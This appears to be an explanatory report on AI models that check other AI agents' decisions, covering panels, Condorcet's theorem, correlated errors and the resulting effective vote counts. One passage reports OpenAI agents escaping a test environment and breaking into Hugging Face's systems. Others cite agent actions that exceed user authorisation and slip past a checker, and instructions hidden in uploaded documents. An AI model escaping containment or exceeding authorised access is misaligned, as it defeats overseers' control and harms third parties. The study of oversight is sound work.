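# How many AI checkers, and how different? Research on multi-agent checking of decisions

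## What does it mean for AI agents to check a decision?

In multi-agent checking, one or more AI models review what another AI model has produced, or proposes to do, before the result takes effect. The models usually work as agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent as a language model that software runs in a loop, in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and plans again. The idea of checking comes from human organisations, which have long separated duties so that no one person can both initiate and approve a consequential action.

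An AI agent might read a mortgage applicant's credit history, payslips and property valuation, and propose to approve the loan. Researchers already put language models in this role. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination in agents' decisions, instructs a model to act as an automated loan underwriter, to approve or decline, and to assign an interest-rate tier from 1 (the best rate) to 5. The agent that makes the proposal is the worker. A checker is an AI model or agent that reviews the worker's output or proposed action; some writers call it an "auditor model". Several checkers that judge the same case make up a panel. The orchestration pattern is how the workers and checkers are arranged, meaning who sees what, in which order, and how the system reaches a final decision.

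### One loan, five patterns

In the simplest pattern, a single checker, which is a second model, receives the worker's proposal along with the file and approves or blocks it. The checker may also send the proposal back with objections for the worker to fix. Microsoft's guide for software developers, *AI agent orchestration patterns*, calls this a maker-checker loop. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) describes a version for business insurance in which a critic challenges the underwriting agent's reasoning in every case. Both agents use the same base model, Claude 4.5, and the paper acknowledges that a critic trained on past underwriting reviews might do better.

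In a voting panel, several checkers receive the same mortgage file and each returns a verdict without seeing the others'. Ordinary software counts the votes. With three checkers and majority rule, two approvals release the loan. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of arranging agents. One, called "independent", looks like a voting panel on a diagram, but it only joins the agents' outputs together and takes no vote, so its results do not carry over to panels that vote.

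In a chain, checkers review the loan one after another, and any of them can stop it. One might test whether the income figures add up, the next might apply the lender's own rules, and the last might look for unlawful discrimination. But agents that work in sequence don't always check each other's work. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a mortgage that four agents handle in turn. One assesses credit, one verifies income, one values the property and one writes the underwriting decision. Each examines something different, and the last works from summaries of what the earlier ones found, so a mistake about the applicant's income can reach the final decision without anyone looking at the payslips again. In the paper's scenario, a regulator later asks why the lender approved the loan, and the lender can only provide four separate databases, with nothing to link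 a step in one to its consequence in the next.

In a debate, the checkers read one another's arguments and reply, usually over several rounds, until they agree or a judge decides. One checker might argue that the applicant's overtime pay is reliable income and another that it is not. Microsoft advises developers to consider keeping such conversations to three agents or fewer, because larger groups are harder to control. One of the *AgentFairBench* prompts resembles a debate, but it tells a single model to simulate an advocate and a sceptical reviewer and have them reach a consensus. Kim and colleagues would not count this as a multi-agent system, because every step happens inside one decision-maker.

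In the last pattern, a coordinator hands the credit, income and property questions to sub-agents, reviews their answers and settles the outcome. *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026), a design for Austrian and German insurers, gives its coordinating agent the power to override, veto or delay a sub-agent's decision that would break a rule or contradict another part of the business. Kim and colleagues list four things a designer still has to decide: how to combine the sub-agents' outputs, whether the coordinator can overrule them, whether memory persists from one round to the next, and when to stop. Two lenders that both use a coordinator could therefore have systems that behave quite differently on the same application.

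### False acceptance, false rejection and robustness

A false acceptance occurs when the checker approves a bad proposal from the worker, and a false rejection occurs when it blocks a good one. For example, if the worker wrongly proposes to refuse a loan to a creditworthy applicant and the checker approves that proposal, the error is a false acceptance even though the loan is refused.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both error rates for one checker in daily use. Claude Code is the company's programming agent. A checker running on the model Sonnet 4.6 reviews its riskier actions before they happen. In a sample of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. Because the second sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere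 from about 9% to 30%.

A single accuracy figure does not distinguish false acceptance from false rejection. If 90 of every 100 proposals are sound, a checker that approves everything is right 90% of the time but catches none of the unsound ones. Letting every checker in a chain block a proposal lowers false acceptance but raises false rejection.

Robustness is how well a decision process keeps its error rate low when cases are hard, members fail, or someone tries to mislead it. For the mortgage, a hard case might be a self-employed applicant with irregular income. A failed member might be a checker still using last year's lending rules. An applicant might also try to mislead the process by hiding instructions to the AI in the text of an uploaded document. An arrangement that does well on ordinary files can still fail in all of these situations.

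### Checking a decision and auditing a company

The word "auditor" also covers people and firms that examine AI companies from outside. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes their work as testing models, verifying a company's claims and checking compliance with regulation. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* discusses a US bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require the largest developers to retain licensed outside verifiers. Such a verifier reports on how a company manages risk and does not check an agent's individual decisions, such as a mortgage approval, before they take effect. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, note that people use "auditing agentic AI" to mean both outside review of an organisation's agents and the use of agents to do the reviewing.

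In practice the two can overlap. In 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers from the evaluation group METR investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). That was too much for a small team to read, so the audit could be only as reliable as the AI that analyzed the transcripts. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI for the analysis and still had doubts about whether its account was true.

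### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for using several checkers instead of one is a theorem about majority votes that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct, and makes two assumptions. The first is that every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half. The second is that voters are right or wrong independently, so learning that one voter got a case right doesn't change the probability that another did. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

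Suppose a panel has three checkers, each right on 80% of mortgage proposals. All three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, since any of the three might be the one that errs. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. For a panel of n checkers, each right with probability p, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k that makes a majority, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k checkers from n.

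| Number of checkers | Each right 80% of the time | Each right 60% | Each right 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 73.3% | 26.7% |

The right-hand column shows what happens when the first assumption fails. Adding two voters to an odd-sized panel can change the result only if the existing majority is a single vote. In that case, two correct new voters reverse a wrong majority with probability (1 − p)p², and two mistaken ones reverse a right majority with probability p(1 − p)². The correction is more likely than the error exactly when p is above one half. When p is below one half, each added pair makes the panel less accurate.

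A lender can test the first assumption, at least on average, by running a checker on old applications whose outcome it knows. Independence is much harder to defend, because checkers that never communicate can still make correlated errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret voting is not enough, since anything that influences several votes at once produces a correlation between them. The entry's first example is shared evidence. All the checkers on a mortgage read the same payslips, so one good forgery could mislead all of them.

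AI checkers can also share other causes of error. Two of them may be copies of one model, and Reid and colleagues point out that a flaw in the specification then appears identically in every copy, unlike in a workforce of people who think for themselves. Checkers from different companies may still have learned from much the same text. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the word "substrate" for everything an AI system depends on and whose failures it inherits: the model, the data that shaped its behaviour, its tools, its safety filters and the computers it runs on. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* illustrates the usual intuition about checking with three engineers sent to inspect a bridge. Their agreement is reassuring because each might have noticed what the others missed. If they share blind spots, they can all make the same mistake, and their agreement will look the same as if they were right.

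An example shows how much this can lower a panel's accuracy. Suppose one mortgage file in ten contains a forgery that fools every checker, and that on the other files each checker is right eight times out of nine, independently of the rest. Each checker is right 80% of the time overall, so testing any one of them would show nothing unusual. But a panel of three deciding by majority vote is right 86.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% if all their errors were independent. For a panel of nine, the figures are 89.9% and 98.0%. Even a larger panel can't exceed 90%, because the forgeries fool every checker.

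The example also illustrates a difficulty that *Jury Theorems* treats as fundamental. We can try to restore independence by sorting cases into kinds, here forged files and honest ones, so that the checkers' errors are no longer correlated within each kind. But the checkers will do worse than chance on some kinds, which violates Condorcet's other condition, that they do better than chance. The two conditions almost never both hold in realistic decisions. Only measurement can show how far real models depart from independence.

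### Why the number and kind of checkers matter now

Agents increasingly act with little human review. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have by default sent actions to an automated checker instead of asking the user to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of those requests. The company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the checker blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers had no project of their own at stake, which probably made them less careful than an engineer working on a live system. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A second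 checker would help only to the extent that it catches the dangerous commands the first one misses, which were about one in nine in this test.

Putting people back in charge of every step would be hard. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that oversight is hard to keep effective when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI systems erodes the skills a human overseer needs. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that its drafters had in mind a fairly bounded system with one result for a person to review. In a chain of agents that delegate to one another, no person sees most of the intermediate results.

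A legislature that wanted AI checkers to fill this gap would have to specify how many or what kind. A lender could comply with a rule requiring only "a second AI check" by running the same model twice. If the rule required three different models, someone would have to decide whether "different" means another company's name on the product, other training data, or a record of making different mistakes. Legislators would also have little existing practice to copy. Reid and colleagues, who consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial services and agent startups, found that as of mid-2026 organisations had many agents but rarely connected them deliberately, with coding tools the main exception.

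A regulator would still need to know whether real panels behave as in Condorcet's theorem, where a larger panel is always better, or as in the forged-payslip example, where going from three checkers to nine triples the computation for an improvement of three percentage points. It would also need to know which differences between models lead them to make different errors, and whether checkers should vote separately, argue, or report to a coordinator. The answers may differ between a mortgage, which a lender can take a day to decide, and a computer command that runs in a second and cannot be undone. Before making any arrangement compulsory, someone would have to test it on enough bad proposals to tell a false acceptance rate of 9% from one of 30%.

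## How much does each extra checker add?

If the checkers in a panel tend to make mistakes on the same mortgage files, another checker helps only on the files where its errors differ from theirs. The effective number of votes measures this as the number of independent checkers that would provide as much information as the correlated panel. In recent measurements on panels of nine to 32 language models, it was mostly between 1.7 and 2.6.

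### From correlation to effective votes

The calculation begins with a pair of checkers. For every test case, write 1 if a checker was wrong and 0 if it was right. The phi coefficient is the correlation between two such lists. If one checker errs with probability a, the other with probability b, and both err on the same case with probability j, then

phi = (j − ab) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Two checkers that each err on 20% of files will both be wrong on 4% of them if their errors are independent, which gives a phi of 0. If both are wrong on 10% of files, phi is (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.375. If they err on exactly the same files, phi is 1.

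For a whole panel, what matters is the share of checkers that are wrong on a given case. When errors are independent, this share stays fairly close to its average, so it seldom passes one half and the majority is usually right. Correlation makes the share swing more from case to case, and variance measures the size of the swing. Let each checker's error have variance v, and let r be the correlation between any two checkers. The variance of the average of k errors is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

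(kv + k(k − 1)rv) / k² = (v / k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)

An average of m independent errors has variance v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With nine checkers and an average phi of 0.391, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. As k grows, m approaches 1 / r, or about 2.6 here, so adding checkers with the same average correlation never makes the panel equivalent to three independent ones.

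| Number of checkers | Effective votes, phi = 0 | phi = 0.2 | phi = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.14 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.46 | 2.18 |
| 32 | 32 | 4.44 | 2.44 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 5 | 2.56 |

### Nine models, two effective votes

Kohli (2026) measured the figure of 0.391 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using a panel of nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated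 their most common answer as correct.

Kohli simulated how the panel would have done if its models had voted independently. Kohli first counted how often each model gave each answer when a given answer was correct, with separate counts for items on which people disagreed little, moderately or a lot. The simulation then drew nine independent votes from these rates and took the majority, 10,000 times for each item. The real panel fell short of the simulated one by 22 percentage points on MNLI, 14 on SNLI and about 8 on AlphaNLI. A fourth test used RewardBench, in which a model picks the better of two responses to a prompt.

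| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single model | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If they had voted independently, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

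The comparison with the best single model is more practical, since a lender could use that model alone. The panel was 0.2 points more accurate than that model on MNLI, a difference within chance, and less accurate on the other three datasets. Kohli picked the best model using the same items that were used to measure its accuracy, which slightly inflates its score, but not by enough to explain a gap of 6.5 points on SNLI. For six of the nine models in the MNLI panel, removing just that model made the majority vote more accurate.

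A panel of five models had 1.96 effective votes on average, and expanding it to nine added only 0.22 of a vote. Kohli describes the five-model figure as 90% of the achievable independence, meaning 90% of what all nine provided. It is about 77% of the theoretical ceiling of 2.56.

Weighting the votes closed little of the gap to the simulated panel. Kohli tried giving more weight to the more accurate models, and also tried Dawid-Skene, a standard statistical method that infers each voter's error pattern without using the right answers. At best, these closed 11% of the gap. Weights that accounted for the correlations closed 21% of it on RewardBench but made the vote less accurate on AlphaNLI. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the models' answers left the MNLI figure between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

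Newer models have not changed the result. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on the same three kinds of item. Most of the models were from 2026, and they included GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3. Together, the 32 models provided 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. A somewhat different set of 32 models provided 1.68 when judging whether online comments were toxic.

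### Shared errors or a shared convention?

The "correct" answers in these datasets are majority opinions, and some of the majorities are small. In 28 of Kohli's 3,000 items, the two most popular human labels tied. Of the 51 MNLI items that every model got wrong, 36 were among the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's supposedly wrong answer. The models also called two sentences contradictory more often than people did. They could share a convention about what "contradictory" means rather than misunderstand the sentences.

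Kohli's figures for people give a rough idea of how much of the models' correlation comes from ambiguous items. Ten human labels drawn at random for each item counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. The draws were independent within each item, so the labels were correlated only because some items split opinion more than others. Under the formula, those counts correspond to an average correlation of about 0.08 on MNLI and 0.16 on AlphaNLI, compared with 0.39 and 0.33 for the models. If ambiguity affects models to the same extent as people, it accounts for about a fifth of the models' correlation on MNLI and half on AlphaNLI.

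The rest needs another explanation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still had only 2.67 effective votes. They had fewer on RewardBench, which has fixed right answers, than on any of the inference datasets. But Kohli's simulation uses human disagreement as its only measure of difficulty, and a sentence that people find easy could still be hard for every model. Li, Yu and Li note that differences in difficulty can by themselves make errors cluster, so we can't infer the cause from the clustering alone.

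They also scored their panel without requiring a single right answer, by comparing the share of models choosing each label with the share of people choosing it. By that measure, 32 models reproduced the spread of human opinion about as well as 2.3 randomly chosen people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. A third measure, which counts how many distinct ways the models depart from human opinion, gave between 4.2 and 6.5. The result therefore depends on what the panel is for, but all of these numbers are far below 32.

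### Why two effective votes do not determine accuracy

The formula assumes that every pair of checkers has roughly the same correlation and that all checkers err about equally often. The first assumption made little difference to Kohli's result. Pairwise correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a method that allows for unequal correlations gave 2.16 votes instead of 2.18.

A bigger limitation is that the formula describes the variance of an average, while a panel's decision depends on whether the average is above or below one half. In the earlier example, where one file in ten contains a forgery that fools every checker, phi is 0.44, so nine checkers have 1.98 effective votes. Yet the majority is wrong on only 10.1% of files, half as often as a single checker.

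Suppose instead that 36% of files are hard, perhaps because the applicants are self-employed. On these, each checker is wrong five times in nine, independently of the others, and on the remaining files it is always right. Each checker is still right 80% of the time overall, phi is still 0.44, and nine checkers still have 1.98 effective votes. But the majority of nine is now wrong on 22.8% of files, compared with 20% for a single checker. As more checkers are added, the majority's error rate approaches 10% in the first case and 36% in the second. A lender that knew only its checkers' accuracy and correlation could not tell which of these panels it had.

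### The error that no number of checkers removes

To get from correlation to accuracy, we need an assumption about how difficulty varies from case to case. A common choice is the one-factor model, which statisticians also use for loans that default together. Each case has a difficulty W that affects all checkers alike, and each checker also has a quirk ε of its own on that case. Both are random numbers from the standard normal distribution, the usual bell curve. A checker's score on the case is

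Z = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε

and the checker is right when Z falls below a cutoff t. To make it right with probability p, we set t = Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. The number ρ is the latent correlation, meaning the correlation between the scores of two checkers.

For a given W, the checkers' errors are independent. In an infinitely large panel, the share of checkers that are right on a case therefore equals each one's probability of being right on it, and the majority is right when that probability exceeds one half. Since ε is as likely to be positive as negative, this happens when √ρ × W is below t. The majority is wrong in all other cases, which have probability

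Φ(−t / √ρ)

For checkers that are 80% accurate, t is 0.84. With a latent correlation of 0.6, t / √ρ is 1.09, so adding checkers can reduce the error from 20% to about 14% at best. Most of that improvement comes early, with three checkers erring 17% of the time and nine erring 15%. If their errors were independent, the figures would be 10.4% and 2.0%.

The value of 0.6 is the approximate average that *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) reports for open-weight models of different families, estimated from a voting experiment with 28 models. The measured values ranged from 0.24 to 0.85. An infinite panel of 80%-accurate checkers would err about 4% of the time at 0.24 and about 18% of the time at 0.85.

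*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that in this model no rule for combining the votes can reduce the error below this limit, even one that uses the checkers' exact accuracies and correlations. On the hardest cases, most of the checkers are wrong, and nothing in the votes distinguishes these cases from easy ones where most are right.

Phi measures the correlation between checkers' recorded errors, while latent correlation measures the correlation between their unobserved underlying scores, which researchers have to infer from the errors. For two checkers that are each 80% accurate, a latent correlation of 0.6 means that both are wrong on about 10% of cases, which gives a phi of 0.37. That is close to Kohli's 0.391, so the two studies are roughly consistent. Wrongly using 0.6 instead of 0.37 in the effective-votes formula would give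 a ceiling of 1.7 votes instead of 2.7. The conversion depends on accuracy. For checkers that are 95% accurate, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a phi of about 0.27, and an infinite panel would cut the error from 5% to 1.7%, a much larger proportional gain.

### "More agents is all you need"

Two years before Kohli's study, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese company Tencent reported large gains from adding agents. In *More Agents Is All You Need*, they put the same question to one model up to 40 times and took the most common answer (for programs, the one most similar to the rest). They tested two sizes of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, harder mathematics, chess positions, general knowledge and programming. Accuracy rose in every combination of model and task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smaller Llama 2 rose from 35% to 59%, beating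 the 54% that the larger Llama 2 scored with one attempt.

In a vote between approving and blocking, checkers that are right 35% of the time would do worse together than alone, because all the mistaken votes go to the same answer. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers. If 35 attempts in 100 reach the correct number and the other 65 are spread over dozens of incorrect ones, the correct number still gets the most votes.

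The baseline was also easy to beat because it was a single attempt by the same model with randomness switched on. Repeated sampling removes the model's occasional mistakes, but it cannot correct a mistake the model makes most of the time. The gains on GSM8K shrank as the models improved, from 24 points for the smaller Llama 2 to 12 for GPT-3.5. One query to GPT-4 scored higher than 40 votes by GPT-3.5 on all five tasks, for example 77% against 70% on general knowledge.

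*More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) confirmed the claim in *More agents* for mathematics, using the same method with up to 25 samples per question, but the models remained easier to mislead with deliberately altered questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, *EMS* (2026) reports that enlarging a voting pool from nine agents to 13 raised accuracy by only 1.52% while using 29.9% more tokens.

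*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) used voting among samples to choose each action of agents that operate websites. On one benchmark, going from ten samples to 20 made almost no difference. On another, the success rate fell from 22.6% with one sample to 15.1% with 20, probably because samples proposing the same action worded it differently, which split the vote. For plain approve-or-reject verdicts, Li and Hai found that repeated samples of one model agreed so closely that a majority of three was hardly better than a single sample. A lender that ran one checker 40 times would pay for 40 runs and mostly get the same verdict.

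### When does a panel beat its best member?

Panels of different models usually beat their average member, even with few effective votes, but beating their best member is harder. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) examined three-model panels drawn from pools of 20 to 30 models. The majority vote beat the panel's strongest model in 9.95% of panels on MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), 4.68% on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and 0.61% on MuSiQue (multi-step reasoning). In many panels, a weaker model correctly answered questions that the strongest one got wrong, but the vote failed to select those answers. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible trios of the five best judges from a set of small models. The best trio scored 89.61%, and the best single judge scored 89.55%.

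*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more favourable to panels. The panel's accuracy on reasoning problems rose steadily with the number of different models, and a panel of four did better than four models that other researchers had trained specifically to pick out correct solutions. However, that comparison doesn't show whether the panel did better than its own best member. The problems also resemble those in the Tencent study, in that wrong answers can differ from one another.

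The clearest success is *SynthAVE*, an Amazon study by Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026). It used 21 checkers, made from seven models with three prompts each, to judge whether a product description supported a stated attribute such as colour. The checkers' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel had about 2.6 effective votes, hardly more than Kohli's. Yet the majority was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single checker. The models were older ones, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

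Part of that advantage comes from how the researchers established the right answers. When the panel's majority agreed with the label a program had originally assigned, as it did for 89% of the products, the researchers accepted that label without human review. A checker that rightly disagreed was counted as wrong. After auditing 400 of these cases, the researchers estimate that the majority and the program were both wrong on about 2.1% of all products. To match the panel, the best single checker would have to be right on roughly three quarters of those products. The panel's advantage is therefore probably real but smaller than three points.

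A panel beats its best member when voting improves on the average member's accuracy by more than the best member does.

| Panel | Effective votes | Average member | Best member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI, 9 models | 2.2 | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Li, Yu and Li, MNLI, 32 models | 2.0 | 66.0% | 72.0% | 68.6% |
| Li, Yu and Li, SNLI, 32 models | 2.2 | 81.2% | 85.3% | 86.5% |
| Li, Yu and Li, AlphaNLI, 32 models | 2.0 | 90.6% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
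| Scarinci and colleagues, 21 checkers | 2.6 | 88.0% | 92.1% | 95.2% |

On SNLI, voting among the 32 models scored 5.3 points above the average model, which beat the best single model, at 4.1 points above average. On MNLI, voting added 2.6 points, less than the best model's 6-point lead over the average. Adding weak checkers to a panel with one very good member is therefore likely to make the panel worse.

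Choosing the best model to use alone requires cases with known answers from the same task. A good record on another task is a poor substitute. Among the 32 models, Grok 4.6 agreed with people least often on MNLI and most often on AlphaNLI. A lender that chose its only checker by the AlphaNLI results would have had the worst of the 32 for MNLI, where the panel was well above the average despite its shared errors.

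## Why do different models make the same mistakes?

Copies of one model make the same mistakes because they are the same model. But Kohli's nine models came from seven families and still provided only about two effective votes. Software engineers ran into a similar problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make programs safer by having different people write separate versions of the same program.

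### Programs written separately that failed together

In N-version programming, several programmers work from one specification without communicating, and the finished versions vote on each output. The combined system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

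Most versions were very reliable: 23 were right at least 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Versions from different universities also failed together. In one case, students had thought of the same shortcut without copying each other. They compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong at the limited precision the program used.

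Eckhardt and Lee had already shown how this could happen in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). For each input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a version fails on it, if we draw the version at random from all those that programmers might have written. We can think of θ(x) as the input's difficulty. Two versions drawn separately fail independently on any given input, so both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

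P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the rate at which two checkers would both fail if their failures were independent, given the average failure rate. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. Suppose checkers err on 60% of the hardest fifth of mortgage files and 10% of the rest. Each then errs on 20% of files overall, and if their errors were independent, two checkers would both be wrong on 4%. The actual figure is 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 8%.

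Varying difficulty is therefore enough to produce shared failures, but the model does not explain why difficulty varies. An input has a high θ if versions from this population of programmers often fail on it. That may be because the problem is hard for anyone, or because the programmers all learned from the same misleading textbook. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions built by different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, versions built by the two methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

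### How often do models choose the same wrong answer?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors in language models. It used recorded answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, the study counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

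HELM's questions have three wrong options each, so two models that both answer wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. The average pair did so 60% of the time. Chance agreement was lower on the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options. A regression estimated how much each shared feature adds to agreement when the others stay fixed.

| Agreement when both models are wrong | Hugging Face | HELM |
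|---|---|---|
| By chance | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average pair | 42.3% | 60% |
| Added if both come from one company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | Not measured |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

On HELM, high accuracy was associated with a much larger increase in agreement between models than being made by the same company was. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 have no publicly known connection, but they gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

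The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Test writers try to make some of them plausible, so two people who both got a question wrong would probably also pick the same option more than a third of the time. Agreement on wrong answers suggests that models tend to make the same mistakes, but it can't be put into the effective-votes formula in place of phi, because phi depends only on whether models err on the same cases.

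In the third test, twenty models used résumés to rate how well 60 applicants suited 30 jobs, and the researchers rated a quarter of the pairs themselves. They defined a model's error as its rating minus the human one. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation comes from the method, because an unusual human rating shifts every model's error in the same direction.

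Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which every firm interviews its top-ranked quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used language models picked at random, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been poor candidates. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire one person, firms were least reliable at hiring the best applicants when they all used the same model. They did best with the newest model from each company. These models were more alike than a random selection, but they were also the most accurate, which outweighed the loss of diversity.

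### CAPA, a measure of similarity

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It takes into account both which questions models get wrong and which wrong answers they give.

The calculation starts with the probability that two models give the same answer to a question. If one model gives option A a probability of 70% and option B 30%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, the models agree with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. The average of this probability over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs.

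The next step is to find how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. Let p₁ and p₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Unrelated models are both right with probability p₁p₂ and both wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If there are s options and the wrong ones are equally tempting, two wrong answers match one time in s − 1. The expected agreement is therefore

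c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (s − 1)

CAPA is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most there could be:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and 1 means they always agree. Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions, always with full confidence, and each gets 80 right. They are both right on 70 questions and both wrong on 10. If their answers were unrelated, their expected agreement would be 0.64 + 0.04 / 3, or 0.653. Phi is 0.375 whichever wrong answers they give, but CAPA depends on how many of the ten questions they both miss get the same wrong answer from each.

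| Shared errors with the same wrong answer | Observed agreement | Phi | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 0.42 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.76 | 0.375 | 0.31 |
| 0 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.375 | 0.13 |

If the questions had only two options, there would be only one wrong answer to give, and CAPA in this example would equal phi.

### Checkers that share the worker's mistakes

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study models that judge other models' work. They had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions twice, once with multiple-choice options and once in their own words. Nine models, some of them among the 39, judged whether the written answers were correct without seeing an answer key. The researchers calculated how similar the models were from their multiple-choice answers.

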